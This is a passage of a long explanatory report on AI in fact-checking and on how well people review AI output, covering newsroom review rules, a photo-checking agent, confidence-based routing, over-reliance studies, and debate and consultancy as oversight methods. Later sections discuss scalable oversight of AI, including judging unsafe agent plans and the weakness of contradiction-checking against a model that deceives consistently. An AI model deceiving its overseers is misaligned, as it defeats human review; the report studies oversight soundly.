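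Careful checking can use up the time that the tool saves. One Norwegian fact-checker expected that checking for hallucinations and verifying all the sources would add a lot of work. The amount of extra work depends on the task. If a chatbot finds the right table in a 300-page report, a fact-checker can confirm the figure in a minute. If it summarises the report, the fact-checker can confirm each sentence but has to read the whole report to find out whether the summary left out something important.

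FactReview's use of several models may catch some errors, since a claim that only one model makes is suspect. But, like two deepfake detectors, the models may make the same mistakes, for example if they find the same misleading web page.

Another Greek organisation, Check4Facts, reverses the usual order by using a machine learning tool after its staff finish a fact-check by conventional means. The tool analyses the text and checks the sources. Achilleas Karadimitriou, who works there, said it sometimes offers sources the team had not considered. *The Impact and Opportunities of Generative AI in Fact-Checking* (2024) reports that fact-checkers also saw a role for generative AI in quality assurance during editing.

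This order prevents the tool from influencing the fact-checkers' first judgment while letting it reveal omissions. But the team still has to do all of its usual work, so this kind of help can improve a fact-check without making it faster.

Organisations also struggle to meet their own standard that readers should be able to repeat a fact-check. Many people in Wolfe and Mitra's study preferred open models, which an organisation can download and run itself, partly because a company can change or withdraw a model it controls. Most still relied on OpenAI's models, which they found easier to use and better at general tasks. A fact-checker can still give readers links to the evidence, but may not be able to reproduce the search that found it.

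### Full Fact's rules

CNTI, a research centre that studies news and technology, reports (2026) that newsrooms with AI policies tend to require human supervision and verification, but that few explain concretely how to do either. Full Fact is more specific. People write all of its fact-checks, and at least two senior team members other than the writer review each one. Staff must fully verify any AI-assisted research before using it. At least one person must review any content produced with AI's help before publication, and Full Fact promises to say clearly when it has used AI to create an image.

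Even full verification covers only what the AI found. Someone can confirm every source in a chatbot's answer without learning that a better source contradicts them all. Procter and colleagues found that Full Fact's reviewers repeat nearly all of the writer's research, which gives them some protection against missing such a source.

Whether each reviewer repeats the check independently matters more than the number of reviewers. Suppose a writer and two reviewers would each miss a particular error 20% of the time. If all three check independently, the error gets through in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of cases. If both reviewers assume the writer has already opened the source, it gets through in close to 20%. Using the same AI tool also makes their checks less independent, since it may mislead all three in the same way.

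Many organisations could not copy the rule, because it requires at least three people for every article. In the IFCN survey, 35.5% of organisations had one to five full-time employees, and 38.3% had cut full-time staff during 2025. *The future of fact checking in the algorithmic society* describes fact-checkers turning to AI to produce more fact-checks faster, partly in response to funding cuts. The organisations with the most reason to use AI may therefore have the fewest people to review its output.

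### The strain on human review

For the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, Ramaa Sharma interviewed 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics in 13 countries in 2026. Most worked in general news rather than fact-checking. Almost all the newsrooms still treated human oversight as the main safeguard for AI-generated content, but several people described it as a growing burden.

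Sannuta Raghu, head of AI product at the Indian news site Scroll, said staff now had to go over AI-assisted material with a "fine-tooth comb", including work they would otherwise have been comfortable publishing. This tired them out, so Scroll limited how much AI-assisted output it expected them to review. Annika Ruoranen, who used to lead responsible AI at the Finnish broadcaster YLE, worried that the reviewing fell on middle managers already responsible for the quality of each day's stories.

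An editor with four hours for reviewing can spend 20 minutes on each of 12 articles. If AI helps the writers produce 24, the editor can spend only 10 minutes on each or let half of them wait. Limiting the number of articles protects the review time for each one, but then faster writing no longer leads to more published work. To publish more without weakening the review, the newsroom would have to hire more reviewers or make each article quicker to check.

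Regulation may increase the pressure to have a review on record. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Veronika Macurova Krizova, who works on AI policy at Czech Television, doubted that this exception would work well in practice. "It is very easy not to open the citation snippets," she said. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the sources an editor opened during a review.

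Fluent and confident answers may make careful review harder still. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania call people's tendency to leave judgment and effort to AI "cognitive surrender". According to the Reuters Institute, in their three studies with 1,372 participants, people adopted AI answers even when these were deliberately wrong, and became more confident regardless. Newsroom reviewers may be less susceptible, as the journalists tested by Schmitt and colleagues were. However, two fact-checking organisations told Cuartielles that relying too much on AI could harm their credibility and even encourage "professional laziness".

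Some newsrooms also look for errors across many outputs at once. James Fletcher, who leads the BBC's work on responsible AI, gave the example of a translation tool that uses male pronouns too often. An editor reading one translation could not detect this, but someone analysing 10,000 could. Similarly, the supplier of a chatbot for migrants offered by Factchequeado, which serves Spanish speakers in the United States, runs regular automated tests, and Factchequeado does its own evaluation every two weeks. Such tests can show how often a system fails and on what subjects, but they do not stop a wrong answer from reaching a reader.

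### How to find out whether reviewers catch mistakes

Interviews cannot establish how well human review works, because fact-checkers can describe only the mistakes they noticed. Bozkurt and colleagues report that people encountered hallucinations. This is evidence that the tools make errors and that staff catch some of them, but it does not show what share they catch.

Published corrections would be more direct evidence, since each one shows that an error got past every reviewer. But newsrooms can report only the mistakes they discover, and they might correct a figure without disclosing that AI supplied the wrong one. An organisation that investigated its mistakes thoroughly could therefore look worse than one that did not.

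An organisation could measure its reviewers' performance by planting errors in AI-assisted drafts and removing any that remained before publication. Suppose it planted 20, and reviewers found 16 of them (80%) along with 12 real errors. If the real errors were equally hard to spot, there were about 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15 of them, and reviewers missed about three. This estimate of missed errors would be too low if the planted errors were more obvious than the ones AI makes, so the organisation should copy real mistakes from earlier drafts. It would also need to plant similar errors in drafts that people wrote unaided, to learn whether reviewers are less careful with AI's work.

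### An agent that checked 82 photographs overnight

In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Mike Caulfield (2026), who is known for teaching people how to evaluate online information, argues that reviewing AI's work will soon be every fact-checker's job. He had spent about a month building an AI agent that researches photographs and writes fact-checks of them, and had refined it on a couple of hundred examples. In November 2026, he gave it 82 new photographs from X, some authentic and some fake, and let it run overnight unsupervised.

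The agent finished while Caulfield was making his morning coffee. He went through all 82 checks and called them brilliant, "far beyond what even one person in a thousand could do". In many of them, the agent discovered that a photograph was a variation on an old one and then relied on earlier fact-checks. He considers this normal and valuable, since human fact-checkers also reuse earlier work and can spend an hour on a claim before finding that someone has already checked it.

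The new research impressed him most. One picture supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying the video game *San Andreas* in 2004. The agent found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It identified Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind the boy and found the publisher's announcement that the Xbox edition would reach North American shops in June 2005. The agent also found the original of a picture showing the wrestler and actor John Cena in a red dress. In the original, published in 2023, he wore different clothes. The agent matched the two using the paper in his hand, a truck's taillight, a white car and the pattern on a wall.

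Caulfield says the output needs human validation but saves hours of work. He expects the profession to thrive, but predicts that by mid-2027 every fact-checker will supervise a largely AI-driven process that handles claims in batches. This goes much further than the supporting role that 73% of organisations expected in February. Most of the interview studies date from 2024 or 2025, when fact-checkers were using considerably weaker models, so their reluctance then is poor evidence of how well such an agent works now.

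The published examples are also much easier to check than a detector's score. Each sentence comes with links, and a reviewer can look at the shelf in the picture and open the publisher's announcement. The reviewer still has to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The Xbox copies show that the picture was not taken in 2004, but a genuine photograph from 2005 would contain them too. The conclusion that someone fabricated the scene depends on the interview and on distorted lettering that suggested AI generation. The agent was right, and Caulfield notes that the image carries Google's SynthID watermark, which the agent could not read.

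Validation could still take a long time. At 15 minutes each, 82 checks would take one person about 20 hours, and the agent could produce another 82 the following night. An organisation that had two more people review every check, as Full Fact does, would need far more time.

### What an independent test would need

Caulfield built the agent, collected the photographs and judged the results himself. He does not say how many mistakes he found, or how well people did on the same photographs. His account is good evidence that the agent can do impressive research, but it does not show how often the agent is wrong.

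In an independent test, someone else would choose the photographs at random from those in circulation, after Caulfield had finished adjusting the agent. The set should include plenty of authentic photographs, because calling a real one fake can do as much harm as missing a fabrication. Experienced fact-checkers would determine the right answers without seeing the agent's work, and mark a case as unresolved if the evidence was insufficient. The agent would lose points for confidently resolving those cases.

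Other fact-checkers would then check the same photographs by hand. Assessors who did not know which checks came from the agent would grade each check on its verdict, whether each source supported the sentence citing it, and whether the check missed important evidence. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports a field test with part of this design, in which notes by AI and human writers competed in the same rating system on X.

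Since Caulfield recommends human validation, the test should also include people who review and correct the agent's checks. Comparing their accuracy with that of the agent alone and people alone would show whether the reviewers improved the results or only approved them. Recording how long they take would show how much time the agent saves once review is counted.

The test would need many more than 82 photographs, because even if the assessors found no mistakes in 82 checks, the agent's true error rate could be as high as about 4%, or roughly three wrong fact-checks a night at that pace.

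## The Google DeepMind experiment on AI help for human raters

In October 2025, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind published experiments in which people and an AI checked sentences from a chatbot's answers, first separately and then together. They also compared nine ways of showing the AI's work to the raters, who did much the same task as professional fact-checkers but were not professionals. The team had an answer key made by other people and could compare the AI's performance with the raters'. Caulfield had judged his agent's fact-checks himself, with no record of how well people would have done on the same photographs.

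### The sentences, the raters and the AI

The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence, from an answer about why some lakes are green, would be "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Three people specially trained in fact verification rated each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers used the majority rating as the correct answer. They dropped any sentence that even one of the three thought needed no assessment.

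The raters came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. After a short tutorial and a quiz, they rated sentences for an hour or more at a time and could search the web as they worked.

The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on fact-checks written by people. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web and picked out relevant quotations. It then explained whether the quotations supported each claim and rated the whole sentence, which counted as accurate only if every claim in it was. Another program checked that each quotation appeared word for word in the search results. This ruled out invented quotations, but not irrelevant ones or ones from unreliable pages.

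### How 50 samples give a confidence score

A language model can give different answers to the same question, because it chooses its words partly at random. The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and discarded the badly formatted results, which left about 33 on average. The more common rating became the AI's rating, and the share of runs that gave it became the AI's confidence:

confidence = runs that gave the more common rating ÷ all valid runs

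If 20 of 33 runs rate a sentence accurate, the confidence is 61%. If 30 do, it is 91%. It can't fall below 50%, because there are only two ratings.

This score measures how consistent the AI is. If the same bad web page misled it in every run, it would be wrong with 100% confidence. On these sentences, though, higher confidence usually meant higher accuracy.

### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

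Confidence-based routing uses that pattern. The researchers accepted the AI's rating when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise used the majority vote of the human raters. This sent 280 sentences, about 15%, to people.

| | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 low-confidence sentences |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People alone, majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| Routing to unaided people | 89.3% | 71.3% |
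| Routing to people who saw the AI's evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

People alone were less accurate than the AI overall, whether their accuracy was 80.6% or the 84.7% given in an appendix. On the 280 doubtful sentences they were more accurate, rating about 200 correctly compared with the AI's 169. Those 30 or so extra correct ratings are 1.6% of the full set, which accounts for the whole rise from 87.7% to 89.3%. Routing therefore achieved complementarity, but the gain was modest. It was also slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result.

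Routing cannot correct the mistakes the AI makes confidently, because no person reviews them. The AI made about 236 errors, and only about 111 were among the 280 sentences sent to people. The other 125 made up roughly three-quarters of the 167 or so errors that remained in the best result, which had 91.3% accuracy. A higher threshold would have sent more of them to people, along with many sentences that the AI judged better than people did.

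### Routing on other tasks

Rishub Jain, the lead researcher, has since moved to Sampura Research, a nonprofit that continues this work. He has also led two studies of other tasks, and routing added little in both.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, routing questions between people and GPT-5-mini gave 69.3% accuracy on a test set of 952 questions. The AI alone scored 68.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI was 19 percentage points more accurate than people, and people were right where it was wrong on only 8.9% of all the questions. On three sets of questions about deception, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

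In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) chose tasks closer to AI oversight, such as recognising an unsafe plan by an AI agent. They collected 3,957 items that were not easy for either people or AI. The majority answer of three unaided people was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3%. The majority was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the items, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0%.

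The routing methods captured almost none of that possible gain. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and type of human rating. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average was 0.3 points below the better of the person and the AI. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time. That is better than chance, but too weak to show reliably when to prefer a person.

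The DeepMind result therefore seems to depend on its task. Routing works only if people know things the AI doesn't in some cases, and a confidence score can identify those cases. Both conditions held when raters fact-checked Gemini's sentences. In Shi and colleagues' tasks, people clearly knew things the AI didn't, but the confidence scores weren't good enough to identify where.

### Which kinds of help made raters more accurate

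For the second set of experiments, Jain and colleagues divided raters into ten groups of about 70 people, spreading those who had taken part in the first experiment evenly across them. One group worked without AI help, and each of the others saw a different selection of the AI's output. The results below are for the 280 low-confidence sentences and are based on individual ratings rather than majority votes.

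| What the raters saw | When the AI's rating was right | When it was wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 69.3% or 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Search results with quoted evidence were the only form of help that clearly raised overall accuracy. The AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences, so the formula for assisted accuracy gives

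0.605 × 79.3% + 0.395 × 64.0% = 73.3%

The paper gives the unaided score as 69.3% in its main chart and 67.3% in its appendix, so evidence added either four or six points. The unaided group's two separate scores fit the 67.3% figure. The result is also less certain because the researchers compared nine kinds of help with the baseline. Even if none had any effect, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one would differ from the baseline by this much.

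The raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did best when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters, which is over-reliance in the strict sense. Out of 100 wrong AI ratings, they would have caught about 45, compared with about 61 for people working alone. The 45% in the table is calculated from the other two figures in its row and was not itself published. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so the harm hardly showed in the overall score.

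Showing raters only the AI's verdict had no clear effect on how often they caught its errors, but showing the verdict with a confidence score made them catch fewer. This is surprising because the AI's confidence was 62% or less on all of these sentences, and the display labelled such scores "low" and warned raters that the verdict could be wrong. Telling people that an assistant is unsure may not be enough to stop them following it.

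Another group saw two full sets of AI output supporting different ratings. This simple form of debate made no significant difference, either when the AI's own rating was right or when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored the output, which was twice as long as the next longest form of help. The AI also had not been trained to argue for both sides. Search results without selected quotations made no clear difference either.

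The researchers also tested whether raters weren't trying hard enough by offering some groups double pay for reaching 80% accuracy. On the sentences the AI got wrong, unaided raters scored 67.1% with this incentive and 61.4% without it. But raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did worse on those sentences than unaided raters with the same incentive, so a lack of effort probably doesn't explain the over-reliance.

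Evidence without a verdict is close to what fact-checkers told interviewers they wanted, although the AI's quotations did not have to come from primary sources. The 208 crowdworkers in *Show me the evidence* also overwhelmingly called evidence the most useful information they saw, whether or not the AI was right and whether or not it gave an explanation. But these were their own opinions, and people can find evidence useful without becoming more accurate.

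### Practised raters gained nothing from the evidence

The 91.3% result came from a later experiment, in which 264 people saw the AI's evidence. Anyone from the earlier experiments could take part again, so many of the 264 had probably practised the task. The 89.3% result for routing to unaided people came from the first experiment, when the raters were newer to the task. The two-point gain may therefore come from practice as well as from seeing the evidence.

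A third wave suggests that practice mattered a lot. Unaided raters individually scored 82.7% on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1% in the first experiment. With routing and majority votes, unaided raters reached 90.3% and raters who saw the evidence reached 90.5%, which was not a significant difference.

Showing people the AI's verdicts now did more harm. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, unaided individuals scored 74.1%, while those who saw the evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scored 70.0%. The AI was still right on only 60.5% of these sentences, so following it could lower people's accuracy more as they improved. Routing to this group still scored 88.9%, slightly better than the AI alone.

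A developer could therefore find that a form of help works for less practised raters, and later discover that it has stopped working or become harmful. Professional fact-checkers have far more practice than any of these raters, so the experiments give little reason to expect that evidence from this assistant would make them more accurate. It might save them time, although every kind of help slowed the raters in the second set of experiments.

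### When is a rater relying on the AI?

Jain and colleagues sorted sentences by whether the AI's final rating was right. A wrong rating can still come with good evidence. Suppose a sentence says a bridge opened in 1923, and the AI quotes a page that says 1932 but misreads it and rates the sentence accurate. A rater who sees only the quotation can spot the wrong date. The analysis would count this as a success on a sentence the AI got wrong, even though the rater relied on the AI's search.

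The researchers acknowledge this limitation, which affects their most encouraging finding. Evidence did no measurable harm when the AI's rating was wrong, but some of that evidence may have been sound. To learn whether evidence can mislead people, they would need to analyze separately the sentences where the quotations supported the wrong rating. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe a broader version of the problem. A language model's output can be partly right, and people may accept some parts and reject others, so a single measure of agreement misses much of what they do.

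The sentences were also unusually easy to check. Each contained a factual claim, and trained people with a search engine could usually agree on whether it was accurate. Someone reviewing a contract of several thousand pages, or an AI's plan for an experiment, may have nothing to look up. An AI can still quote the relevant clause or calculation, but that doesn't help the reviewer much in working out whether the clause or calculation is correct.

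### ChatGPT's explanations and Wikipedia passages

An earlier experiment with a weaker model found a similar pattern. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims written to fool fact-checkers were true. Some participants had no help. Others saw ten Wikipedia passages, ChatGPT's verdict and explanation, or both. ChatGPT based its explanations on the same passages and reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

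| | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 61% | 49% | – |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

Overall, people were about as accurate with passages (73%) as with explanations (74%), but those with explanations took less than half as long. When ChatGPT was wrong, people with explanations were less accurate than people who had neither. Some participants said the explanations looked convincing, especially those that quoted the passages.

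The last row suggests that giving people the source passages may not cancel out the effect of a wrong verdict. Participants who saw both the passages and a verdict took as long as those who saw only the passages, so they probably read them. Yet they caught fewer of ChatGPT's errors than the passages-only group. With 16 people in each group, that difference could be chance, but it is in the same direction as in the DeepMind results, where adding reasoning and verdicts to the evidence also made people miss more errors. A fifth group, who saw arguments for and against each claim, avoided much of the over-reliance but were no more accurate than people who read the passages.

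The pattern has persisted with stronger models. Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help, neither of which consisted of evidence alone. One showed people up to three possible answers, with reasons, in random order. When Sonnet's own answer was wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time unaided but only 20.6% with this help. The other kind split a question into smaller ones and filled in most of the answers, with a similar result. People also recognised fewer of the detailed unsafe plans by AI agents with the two kinds of help (81.2% and 84.9%) than unaided (89.7%). The researchers caution that these comparisons do not prove that the help caused the differences.

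### Who is better at the task matters

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 106 experiments, most of which let a person make the final decision after seeing the AI's output. When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations on average. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by an average of 0.54 standard deviations.

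Vaccaro and colleagues give an example from a team that ran the same experiment on different tasks. When classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer.

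This helps explain why routing worked for Jain and colleagues. The AI was more accurate overall, so letting people decide every case would have reduced accuracy. Routing gave people only the sentences on which they were more accurate than the AI. It can't do this when the AI's confidence doesn't identify those sentences, or when there are hardly any, and both become more likely as AI improves.

The meta-analysis also found that explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference on average. The DeepMind results suggest one reason, that help can raise accuracy when the AI is right and lower it when the AI is wrong. Another may be that few experiments let participants learn from feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same experiments and found that only 10 of the 74 papers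 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers as they went along. With this feedback, people who were given explanations tended to do better with the AI than the better of person or AI alone, by 0.30 standard deviations, though the true figure could be zero. Without it, they tended to do worse, by 0.31 standard deviations.

None of these experiments compared people with and without feedback, so feedback may not have caused the difference. If it did, raters could learn from feedback when to trust an AI's explanations. But feedback requires known answers, and human overseers are most needed where nobody has them. A developer could train raters on cases with known answers, but what they learned might not apply to harder cases.

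### Law students who caught most of an AI's errors

Verdicts with explanations don't always reduce accuracy. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested them on a legal task. When someone is sued over a debt and doesn't respond, a court can rule for the creditor by default, but it must first check that the creditor has met certain requirements. Staff at the Los Angeles court have about four minutes per case for this, and the files average 55 pages.

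The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without an AI assistant. For each requirement, the assistant recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and gave a short explanation with quotations. Each quotation linked to the original page, usually with the passage highlighted. Averaged over the seven requirements, accuracy was about 88% for unaided students, 93% for the assistant alone, and 94% for assisted students. The assisted students also took 26% less time.

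Students who used the assistant caught most of its mistakes. But Worledge and colleagues also found some over-reliance, since unaided students tended to do slightly better on the cases the assistant got wrong. The contrast with the DeepMind raters is therefore smaller than it first appears. The raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts caught about 45% of its errors, and "most" means only that the students caught more than half.

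The legal assistant was wrong about 7% of the time, while the DeepMind AI was wrong on nearly 40% of its low-confidence sentences, so a tendency to follow the assistant hurt the students' accuracy much less. Jain and colleagues also found that when people rated the whole set, including the sentences on which the AI was confident, assisted raters did better than unaided ones but worse than the AI alone. The law students did slightly better than their assistant, but the difference was too small to be statistically reliable.

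The legal recommendations were probably easier to check too. If the assistant gives 4 December 2022 as the date of the last payment, a student can check the date on the cited page. All the relevant evidence is in the file, and the law specifies what that evidence has to show. A DeepMind rater, by contrast, had to decide whether a web page was trustworthy and whether another page might contradict it. Worledge and colleagues found that the assistant saved the most time on requirements that otherwise meant searching many pages for a particular fact.

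The students' training and legal background may also have helped, but none of these studies varied expertise, ease of checking and the AI's error rate separately, so it isn't clear which mattered most. The students used the assistant for only a few hours. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the Los Angeles court, where staff would have less time for each case and many more chances to get used to accepting the assistant's recommendations.

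## Experiments with debate, AI critics and two-sided arguments

In most of the experiments described so far, one assistant gave people its answer and its reasons, and people often followed it when it was wrong. One possible remedy is to have an AI also argue against that answer. Researchers have tested this mostly with lay people as judges, and the results depend heavily on how often the AI is right to begin with.

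### Debate, consultancy and critique

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers, and a judge, who may know much less than they do, decides which is right. If one debater misdescribes a long contract, the other can point to the clause that contradicts the description. A developer could also train AIs to win debates, which should teach them to avoid claims that an opponent can refute. All this works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) puts it.

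In consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. Questions may expose a contradiction or a gap in the AI's knowledge, but the judge has to notice these without an opposing AI's help. Researchers mostly use consultancy as a baseline for debate, and usually tell the consultant which answer to defend, so that it is wrong about half the time. In open consultancy, the AI defends the answer it chooses. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that open consultancy is closer to how people normally use a chatbot, since they have one model's answer and must decide whether to accept it.

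In critique, an AI reads a piece of work and lists its faults. This suits computer code or a long report better than debate does, because the critic doesn't need a rival answer to defend. Critique helps the judge because checking an alleged fault is usually easier than finding one. It is unclear whether this will still help as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding that larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise.

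### Early debates about unread stories

Michael and colleagues used human debaters to stand in for future AI systems that argue well. Their 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters had read. The debaters could show the judge short quotations from the stories, which the software marked as genuine.

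Each debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the final probability the judge gave their answer. A judge who ended at 50% gave both debaters −1, and one who ended at 75% gave about −0.4 to the favored debater and −2 to the other. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. In 52% of the consultancy errors, the consultant had kept the relevant evidence from the judge, which a more skilled consultant would presumably do more often. In 46% of the debate errors, the honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation, which a more skilled debater would do less often.

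Debate and consultancy did equally well when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Carro, Mester and colleagues describe the results since then as mixed in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), debates between language models helped judges who could not see the text. But when Kenton and colleagues (2024) gave AI judges the same information as the debaters, debate was not consistently better than having the judge answer directly. Some of the benefit in the story experiments may therefore have come from the quotations, which showed judges parts of a text they could not otherwise read.

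### Judges who already had an opinion

Fact-checkers and AI overseers often already have opinions about what they are judging, whereas nobody has an opinion about a story they haven't read. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) screened 650 people and chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges rated claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. They answered before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o. The researchers recorded 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

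| Judges' views | Debate: before and after | Consultancy: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2%, 71.1% | 63.4%, 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0%, 69.0% | 59.3%, 64.3% |
| All | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Its final advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, though the sceptics' figure could easily be due to chance. The mainstream judges' advantage was large partly because consultancy made them less accurate. They abandoned a correct answer in 22.9% of consultancies but only 8.6% of debates. Across both groups, judges who started with the right answer switched about half the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one.

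These results depend on the consultant being wrong about half the time. Based on the numbers Rahman and colleagues publish for each type of session, judges were right in about 84% of consultancies when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. By the formula for assisted accuracy, judges would have been right about 70% of the time, the same as with debate, if the consultant had been right 70% of the time, and about 79% of the time if it had been right 90% of the time. These are rough estimates, because judges might respond differently to a consultant with a better record. But they suggest that debate mainly protects judges from an AI arguing for something false, and that a reliable adviser could still produce higher accuracy overall.

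Carro and colleagues ran a larger trial with a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Their 507 participants judged statements on ten little-known topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The debate group started below 50%, the score expected from guessing, so part of its gain may have been regression to the mean. Each of these two groups had roughly 80 to 90 people, so the nine-point difference in their final scores could also be due to chance. The researchers wrote the statements, and no subject expert checked them.

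Combining several judges helped more. When Carro and colleagues pooled the votes of people who had seen a debate and gave more weight to confident votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another added nothing. Among AI judges, debate made GPT-5.2 more accurate, but most of the other models showed no clear improvement and some got worse.

Human judges can also be swayed by things that have nothing to do with the truth. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found this by varying the style of the arguments and the order of the speakers.

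### Questioning a model that is usually right

A human overseer will often know the AI's answer and that the AI is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people in that position. Their first study gave 192 people, recruited through Prolific, four questions each, with two possible answers per question. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, so most people would know little about them. The researchers had already collected an AI model's answers, and they chose the questions so that the model was right on exactly three of each person's four.

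Participants first answered alone and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then questioned the model, without using the web, and answered again. Half of them also saw the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation, which is much like a one-round debate. The model was GPT-3.5, although the paper also names GPT-4 as the model in this study.

People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model. The model's own answers were right 75% of the time, so people would have done better by copying them. Those who saw both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the model's answer was wrong, people who had seen both arguments were clearly more accurate than the others. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs confirmation.

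The study also shows how far the conversation moved people. Recchia and colleagues measured confidence in log-odds, where p is the probability a person gives to the model's answer:

log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

On average, people's confidence in the model's answer rose by 1.51 in log-odds when the answer was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. Someone who started at 50% would end at about 82% in the first case and 69% in the second. People could therefore tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but the conversation still made them more confident in the wrong ones.

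In 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong, the participant ended up with the right one. The researchers read all 72 conversations and found that in 40, the participant had caught the model contradicting itself or had worked out the answer from what it told them. In another 20, the model had changed its answer and argued for the right one. Looking for contradictions would be much less useful against a model that made consistent mistakes or was good at deceiving people.

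### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

In the second study, people had more time and could use the web. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in Britain, who each answered 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, they gave a first estimate, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and gave a second estimate. They then searched online for about 20 minutes, recording their screens, and gave a final estimate. The researchers told them that the AI was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". GPT-4 was again right on 75% of the questions.

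About half of the freelancers also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. One suggestion, for the Lojban questions, was to find the exact meaning of the words that differed between the two translations. The list made no clear difference to accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. In the first wave of 67 people, those with the list did slightly worse. Subject experts judged that only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so better suggestions might still help.

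After doing their own research, people were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. This happened even in the second wave, when each correct answer earned a $15 bonus. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for and favour information that supports what they already believe. Someone who confirms two true statements in an AI's explanation may take them as support for its conclusion, even though the mistake is in a third statement.

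Another possible explanation is that, on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, easily found web pages point to the wrong answer. To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers would need to know how confidence changed on the same questions among people who researched them without seeing the AI's answer. They did recruit ten people who worked without AI, who averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answers. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the answers held the others back, but their scores do show that careful research could find most of the correct answers.

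### Why people did well in the Bowman study

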